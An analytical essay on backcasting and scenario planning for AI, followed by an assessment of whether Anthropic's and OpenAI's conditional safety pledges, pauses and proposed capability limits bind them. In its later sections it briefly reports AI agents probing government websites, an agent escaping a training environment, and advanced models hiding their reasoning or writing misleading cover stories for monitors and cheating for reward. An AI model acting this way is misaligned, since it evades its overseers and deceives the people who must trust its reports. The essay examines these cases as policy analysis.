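Forecasters estimate what is likely to happen, while writers of exploratory scenarios describe several possible futures without favouring one. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British officials, describes five such futures, which differ on six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, whether it stays controllable and how far countries cooperate. In "Augmented Growth", international standards keep AI systems mostly secure and the economy booms. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly every mental task, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety because they are racing each other.

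The office did not estimate how likely each scenario was. It also left out anything the British government might do, so that officials could test their own policies against each future. For the first set of scenarios, in 2023, it chose five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible and incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they found most varied and informative.

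The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* started with nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers, and ended with five scenarios. One question was whether anybody knows a method that reliably gives AI systems their developer's goals, even when the systems are too capable for people to judge their work. This left open whether alignment would succeed, whereas the worldbuilding contest had stipulated a good outcome.

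Choices about what to include affect exploratory scenarios too. The Centre for Future Generations left out of its scenarios the case in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered the case unlikely. Buterin's hopes for wider access to models depend on something very like that case, but an official who read only these scenarios might never consider it.

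The British scenarios include a brief remark that more positive futures are possible "with the right intervention". A backcast describes one of those futures and the intervention that would lead to it. People can also use scenarios and backcasts to check each other. For example, someone whose plan relies on a treaty in 2029 could ask what would happen to the plan in "Take-Off", where countries barely cooperate.

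### A worked example for 2035

The following plan is hypothetical, and its dates and thresholds are invented. It starts from one of Amodei's conditions, that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Nearly all the companies in the test he cited failed it.

The planner first defines the end state. "Safer DNA synthesis" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether it had been achieved. In a better version, testers posing as ordinary customers send disguised orders for dangerous sequences to every company that sells synthetic DNA, and by December 2035 no more than one order in 100 gets through.

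The next step is to check that this future is consistent. Vaccine researchers need some of the same sequences, so it must also have a licensing system that lets them buy what they need. Desktop machines that make DNA would let people avoid the companies, so the plan has to cover those machines too.

The planner then works backwards. Companies that refuse orders voluntarily will lose customers to companies that don't, so laws have to be in force well before 2035. Legislators need a technical standard to put into those laws, and the people writing the standard need to know which disguises currently work. Each step also needs someone responsible for it. The table lists signs of failure that would appear before the deadlines, since a warning on the day would leave no time to respond.

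| Milestone | Due | Owner | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than one disguised order in 100 gets through | December 2035 | Companies that sell synthetic DNA | More than one in ten still gets through in 2033 |
| Screening laws cover nearly all sales of DNA and desktop machines | December 2032 | Legislatures of the main producing countries | One of them has no bill by the end of 2030 |
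| Companies share alerts, so that a buyer can't split an order among them | June 2031 | The sellers' trade association | The two largest sellers haven't joined by the end of 2029 |
| All new desktop machines refuse dangerous sequences | December 2030 | Manufacturers | Testers can still make one on a machine sold in 2029 |
| A standard sets out which sequences to check | December 2028 | An international standards body | Its members have no agreed draft by the end of 2027 |
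| Testers repeat the 2026 essay's test and publish the results | December 2027 | The American and British governments | Nobody has paid for the test by June 2027 |

The last step is to compare the plan with the present. In the test Amodei cited, 36 of 38 companies filled the order, or about 95%, so that rate has to fall by a factor of nearly 100. Amodei set no deadline for his condition, but under this version the first sign of failure could come in June 2027.

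The planner can also use the plan to find the milestone least likely to be met. Suppose four of the five milestones before 2035 each have a 0.8 chance of being met, assuming the earlier ones are, but the laws have only a 0.3 chance. The chance of meeting all five is 0.8⁴ × 0.3, or about 0.12. Making one of the easier steps certain would raise this to 0.15, while raising the chance of the laws to 0.5 would bring it to 0.20. If the costs are similar, the planner should work on the laws first.

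Even so, the table doesn't show how to get rival countries to pass similar laws. It lists a date and an owner for that step, which can make it look more settled than it is. A backcast can assume its hardest step will happen without explaining how, just as a worldbuilding entry can, but readers can find that assumption more easily in a table than in a short story.

### Two pathways for AI

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* applies some of this method to AI as a whole. Its two reports, published in August 2025, each describe a world in 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts and taking several rounds of comments. In the first, "Tool AI", people use powerful and often narrow systems that speed up progress without replacing human judgement. In the second, a d/acc world, people build technology from the bottom up, with defence and privacy included from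 the start. Anthony Aguirre contributed to the first report and Buterin to the second.

In its announcement of AI Pathways, the Foresight Institute asked what kinds of futures are possible and "what would it actually take to get there?" The second question is typical of backcasting. The institute described each of its two scenarios as "plausible given specific conditions" and mapped both with timelines, tensions and enabling conditions. But it didn't want to prescribe a preferred outcome, so AI Pathways combines backcasting with exploratory scenarios. Its endpoints are fixed, but the people involved don't have to prefer them.

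The d/acc report is quite specific about energy. It describes neighbourhoods with solar panels and batteries that stay connected to the main grid but can separate from it at once when it fails. Owners earn money by storing cheap power and helping to keep the grid stable, so the batteries pay for themselves and don't depend on generosity. The report also notes that rich communities could afford several days of backup while poor ones remained vulnerable.

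A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that successful projects would sell services to the grid, but he thought batteries were far too expensive to store several days' worth of power. Both can be true, because income from the grid can pay for an evening of backup much more easily than for several days. If a household uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day and storage costs $300 per kilowatt-hour, covering an evening that takes 3 kilowatt-hours costs $900, and the battery can earn money every day. Covering four days costs $12,000, and most of that capacity sits idle until a long power cut.

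The commenter also objected to farms in shipping containers if they would rely on artificial light, and doubted that very small nuclear reactors could compete with ordinary power outside remote places such as parts of Alaska. These objections give the scenario's writers something to fix, such as a target price for storage and a date, though they don't refute the scenario. A condition as vague as "if we steer it wisely" would probably not draw such specific criticism.

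Writing in the past tense makes the conditions harder to see. The d/acc report looks back from 2035, so in a passage the commenter quoted, lower costs and new sources of income "made distributed systems profitable". This presents a condition as history, a habit Grunwald criticised, and a backcast in the past tense does it throughout. The writer could avoid the problem by listing the same items again as things that haven't happened yet.

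### The hard step in Tool AI

The Tool AI pathway depends on companies and governments not building more general and autonomous systems, even though these might be more profitable. The same commenter quoted a fragment of the report in which nearly every expert interviewed preferred this kind of future, "at least for the near term". This surprised him because only one of the 39 people who answered his survey on the forum had chosen a ban on AI agents.

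Erkers replied that the experts saw Tool AI as a great solution but mostly a temporary one, and that they might have answered differently if the question had been about making it permanent. She thought they valued it because people could still choose to develop AGI later, when they were better prepared. The two results are also compatible because someone can prefer a world without autonomous AI and still not want a government to forbid it.

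Her answer means that 2035 is an intermediate stage. A complete backcast would need to state what people should have ready before they move on to AGI, and who decides whether they are ready. Without that, the pathway has the same loophole as the worldbuilding contest, where an entry could stop just before a disaster.

The report is more definite about how wealth would be distributed. It proposes national and regional funds that would own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories and pay dividends to citizens, giving them an income even if they lost their wages. Legislatures can set up such funds, so it is clear who would be responsible. The commenter thought the idea very important but noted that the report still predicted poverty would be a problem.

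Aguirre has said more about how to keep AI a tool. The description of *Tools or Agents?* (2025), an Existential Hope Podcast episode with Aguirre as the guest, lists incentives, liability and design choices. The Future of Life Institute's later *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* adds limits on access, guardrails outside the AI itself and international cooperation. Liability is a fairly modest change that one country can make. International cooperation is much harder, but without it, a country that adopts the other measures may fear that its rivals will build the more powerful systems.

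Petrini and Erkers' scenario also compares poorly with the present. The Government Office for Science reports that AI systems already operate with high autonomy and surpass experts in some fields. When Petrini and Erkers published the scenario, readers could still think of it mainly as a choice about what to build next. Following it now would mean restricting products that many companies use every day, which usually meets more resistance than stopping something new.

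The Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents both pathways as alternatives to a default race towards AGI and covers ways to combine them. They are partly compatible, because secure infrastructure would help in either world. But somebody has to enforce limits on access to powerful AI, and d/acc's supporters distrust central authority. The pathways' conditions conflict over which models anyone may download, so someone who combines them has to decide that question.

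### What the forecasts add

The Foresight Institute asked for probabilities, which the contest's organisers did not. It worked with Metaculus on forecasting questions about milestones in each pathway, and offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments. That competition ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open for forecasts until 2030, five years before the scenarios end.

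In the autumn of 2025, Metaculus still listed AI Pathways in the menu beside its questions. By June 2026 the menu listed other subjects instead, such as the American midterm elections. A site has to make room for new topics, so this is only weak evidence that people stopped paying attention. Still, milestones keep conditions in view only while somebody is looking at them, and nobody in the project is responsible for responding if a forecast falls.

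In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of February 2033 for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041. They therefore thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a system before the Tool AI scenario ends in 2035. A general system doesn't have to act autonomously, but the forecast suggests that people who want the Tool AI world will probably have to hold AGI back on purpose, because they can't count on it arriving too late to matter.

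A forecast of whether people will meet a milestone also doesn't show whether the good future depends on it. Suppose forecasters give the milestone a 0.4 chance, and put the chance of the good future at 0.5 if people meet it and 0.1 if they miss it. The overall chance of the good future is then 0.26, and the milestone matters a great deal. If the chance were 0.26 either way, the overall chance would be the same, but meeting the milestone would make no difference. It might just be a pleasant detail of the story. Forecasters would need longer to produce three numbers for each milestone than one, and their forecasts about 2035 would be hard to score for years. But funders could use the numbers to see which steps deserved their money.

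### Do backcasts change policy?

The best evidence on this question comes from the Netherlands, where researchers ran backcasting projects on sustainability in the 1990s. *Past and Future of Backcasting* (2006), by Jaco Quist and Philip Vergragt, describes how the method moved from experts' calculations to workshops with companies, officials and campaigners. The workshops help with finding someone to take responsibility for each task, because a company is more likely to accept a task it helped choose.

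Quist, Vergragt and Wil Thissen revisited three of the Dutch projects in *The Impact and Spin-off of Participatory Backcasting* (2011). After five to ten years, they found substantial follow-up from projects on new protein foods and on combining different uses of land, but little from one on household food. Most of the effects were in niches, such as research programmes and small groups of companies, rather than in national policy. They concluded that backcasting can lead to real activity but doesn't do so automatically. Three cases without a comparison group can't show how much would have happened anyway, and companies had other reasons to develop meat substitutes.

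Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is a stronger case, although Parliament didn't call it a backcast. It set a legal target for emissions in 2050 and required the government to set limits for each five-year period on the way. An independent committee reports to Parliament every year on whether the country is on course. Britain met its first three limits, though a recession and the closure of coal-fired power stations made this easier. Still, the five-year limits, the government's responsibility for meeting them and the committee's scrutiny all survived several changes of government.

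AI would be harder to manage this way. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same every year, whereas a test for dangerous AI abilities may be out of date within months. The committee can also let a government catch up after a bad year, but if somebody releases an uncontrollable AI system in 2031, there may be no chance to make up for it later. A backcast for AI therefore needs early signs of failure even more than a climate backcast does.

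Even people who know backcasting can still describe the outcome without its conditions. The Future of Life Institute teaches backcasting in a course on worldbuilding, and its chief executive contributed to the Tool AI report. Yet the institute's short description of AI Pathways says that controllable systems "accelerate progress without replacing humans", and doesn't mention what would stop companies from replacing them. There was room for only a sentence about each pathway, and the writer used it to describe the outcome.

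A good name may help keep the conditions in view where a table can't. Someone who repeats "Tool AI could cure cancer" keeps part of the condition, because the name limits the kind of AI, whereas "the compressed 21st century" names only the benefit. The protection is modest, since any company can call its product a tool.

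## Do conditional optimists change course when their conditions fail?

A condition in an optimistic essay matters only if the author would act differently when it isn't met. This is hard to check for most writers, who can change little except their advice. The leaders of AI companies can stop training a model, so their conduct is a better test.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described a world of widespread flourishing and added, "But this outcome is not guaranteed." In his essays, Amodei promised great benefits if people deal with the risks. Both men's companies have since had to decide what to do while the risks remained.

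### A pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, based on "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

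This condition was usable and affected what Anthropic did. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The company switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. But it could do so without undue burden, so we can't tell from this episode what it would have done if it had been unable to meet the condition. Failure was more likely at later levels, and Anthropic had left the safeguards for those levels largely undefined.

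On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge, partly because the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic also blamed the political climate, which had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it thought one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

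That last reason is an odd one for dropping a pledge to pause, because the old policy called for stopping if the necessary safeguards were impossible. Anthropic rejected defining the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, and instead openly rewrote the policy "before we reach these higher levels". This was more honest than quietly lowering the standard, but it removed the pledge before it could become hard to keep.

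Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase alludes to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will beg them to let him go. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

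Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It sets "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, which Anthropic promises to grade openly, and requires a risk report every three to six months. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. By 26 May, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

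Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise from an AI company worthless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". She also objected that it had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms. Anthropic says it always meant the policy to be a living document, so revising it was within the rules. But outsiders can't rely much on a pledge that its author can rewrite shortly before it applies.

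### The charge of racing

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning people about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Steven Pinker, who had retold Romer's contrast between the two kinds of optimism.

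Some evidence supports the charge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the increase came from AI's help with research (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down while METR was gathering its evidence.

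This isn't necessarily hypocrisy. A person can favour higher taxes without sending the government extra money, because one person's payment wouldn't fund a school. But it does mean Amodei's call for a slowdown is weak evidence of what his company would do.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) addressed the same charge twelve days after the statement came out. Amodei wrote that his strategy, a "Race to the Top", means adopting responsible practices and making rivals want to copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For years he has asked people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He admitted that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

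He considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He also believed that people can build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition for stopping is explicit but very weak. The old pledge required a pause if safeguards weren't ready, whereas the new one requires a stop only if Anthropic concludes that safe AI is impossible. Nobody is likely to prove that, so the condition can work as permanent permission, much as requiring proof of safety can work as a permanent ban.

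### What the companies did alone

Both companies have nevertheless slowed down without waiting for an agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for the second time in three months. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. The earlier pause, in July, followed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

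These pauses are real changes of course, but OpenAI was reacting to incidents and had not specified in advance what would make it stop. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell what would trigger or end the next pause. Even the trigger in September is unclear, since the company later mentioned an agent that escaped from a training environment.

Anthropic acted even though no incident had prompted it to. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic would use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and had paused general releases of new frontier models until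 its classifiers improved.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By METR's estimate, though, a company that works at twice last year's pace for 46 weeks still makes as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace. The loss would be even smaller because only pretraining stopped.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research on improving future ones. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic adopted on its own is about a sixth to a quarter as long.

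Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as a first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement, one of Amodei's five principles for a federal law. The others include outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei has therefore asked for a collective condition and given at least one number for it. Meeting that condition also requires a willing government. In September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with China's president to share information about AI's dangers.

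### A limit on how smart AI can be

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed another collective condition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls human empowerment both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The two executives wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

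They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over $N$ words

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

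The proposal doesn't state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman's "good governance" was vague in the same way. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is about right as a description of what OpenAI must do in the near term, but it is too harsh on the principle, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards would be a limit if somebody enforced it.

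Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's curve of pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He wrote that uncertainty about alignment means people must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI builds better AI unsupervised.

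But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could game it, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error. The last drawback is particularly awkward because reinforcement learning is one of the methods that worry researchers most. Capable models learn to cheat when cheating earns a higher score, so a cap on loss alone could make training riskier.

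Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much a cap might slow progress. Among open models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months. The uncertainty range is 35% to 75%, which corresponds to about 34 to 16 months. Ivanov doubted that the result would necessarily apply to the leading companies, especially if a cap made them put everything into the later stages. Even on the central estimate, the cap would only slow progress, so the safeguards would still have to be ready.

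### Who decides whether the condition is met?

Anthropic itself decided that its old thresholds were too ambiguous, and it will decide in January whether its preparations are good enough. Outside judges have had some access, but not enough for the public to check their conclusions.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples left out of the public version, it also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A model that is safe only because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves,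 but an outsider who saw only the verdict of "low risk" might think that Anthropic had met its condition.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) raised a similar problem. According to the report, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It doesn't accept payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR has to stay on good enough terms with the companies to be invited back.

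Small differences in wording can also affect whether a condition is met. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall factor had passed 2, though it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a rule had required a pause at 2, the choice between "not yet" and "about" would have determined whether Anthropic had to stop. Within months, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research.

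Employees have information that outsiders lack. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees who knew what was at stake feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

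The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. OpenAI wants its first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If the sources are right, that limit may be close or already passed. But the sources were anonymous, and "many" employees could mean a small share of either company.

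OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Its first point matters when judging pauses, because a company that delays a release but uses the model to develop the next one has protected customers without slowing the race. Anthropic's 14-day wait directly addresses this problem, but only for that period.

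### Disclaimer or collective condition?

On one reading of this record, a condition that a company drops under competitive pressure was only ever a disclaimer. Anthropic promised to pause, found that it might have to, and removed the promise. According to ArcaMax, OpenAI took the word "safely" out of its mission statement in 2024. If competition always justifies building the next model, safety conditions will never stop anyone, because competition is what makes them hard to keep.

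On the other reading, the condition always applied to AI developers collectively, and Anthropic was wrong to write it as a promise about itself. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and stops for a year. Its rivals catch up after three months, so the world reaches the next level of AI at most three months late. If the chance of disaster is 5% when the careful leader gets there first and 8% when a rival does, stopping alone makes things worse. A shared pause that cut the chance to 3% would be better for everybody.

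This argument is sound as far as it goes, but every company can tell itself that it is the careful one. Buterin objected to much the same reasoning in the "plan C" that Alexander described. The argument also fits badly with Anthropic's own strategy. Amodei thinks that one company's example influences the others very strongly, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar policies within months of the first pledge. If companies follow one another's example, a pause might also influence rivals and governments. The best reply is that companies readily copy a practice that demands little of them, but not one that would lose them the lead. Even so, the claim that a pause "changes little" is a guess, since no leading company has stopped long enough to test it.

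The short pauses are only weak evidence that a company's condition is real, because a company with a mere disclaimer might also pause for the good publicity. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day it announced its delay, so the announcement at least didn't frighten investors. Suppose a company with a real condition has a 0.8 chance of delaying a model by six weeks when its safeguards aren't ready, and a company with a disclaimer has a 0.4 chance. Someone who was 50% confident that the condition was real should then move only to 67% after seeing the delay. If the chances of a year-long stop were 0.3 and 0.01, seeing one would move the same person from 50% to about 97%.

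Other conduct would be more informative, and some of it may come soon.

| Situation | If the condition is a disclaimer | If the condition is collective |
|---|---|---|
| Congress considers a 60- to 90-day wait for everyone | The company praises the idea and lobbies for exceptions | It supports a version that binds itself and lets outsiders check |
| Rivals agree to a common limit | It finds a reason to stay out | It signs, and accepts a limit that would affect its next model |
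| It reaches the limit before its safeguards are ready | It asks for a looser limit | It stops, as its rivals must |
| Rivals or governments refuse to cooperate | It keeps building and repeats the same promises | It may keep building, but it says the condition has failed and lowers its forecast |

The last row is the easiest test to pass, because a company can revise a forecast without losing ground to its rivals. A leader who thinks governments won't act should give a forecast close to the chance of a good outcome if the condition fails. Anthropic wrote in February that discussion of safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level, and Amodei wrote in November that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small. Both statements can be true, but he didn't use them to estimate how likely the right choices are.

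Anthropic has also supplied a test of its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down. If companies agree to slow down and the figures stay the same, the agreement will have changed very little.

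The January decision will come sooner. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on security and alignment isn't satisfactory. Outsiders would learn much from the decision only if Anthropic published its standard before training starts and let an evaluator who has seen the unredacted results say whether it met that standard.
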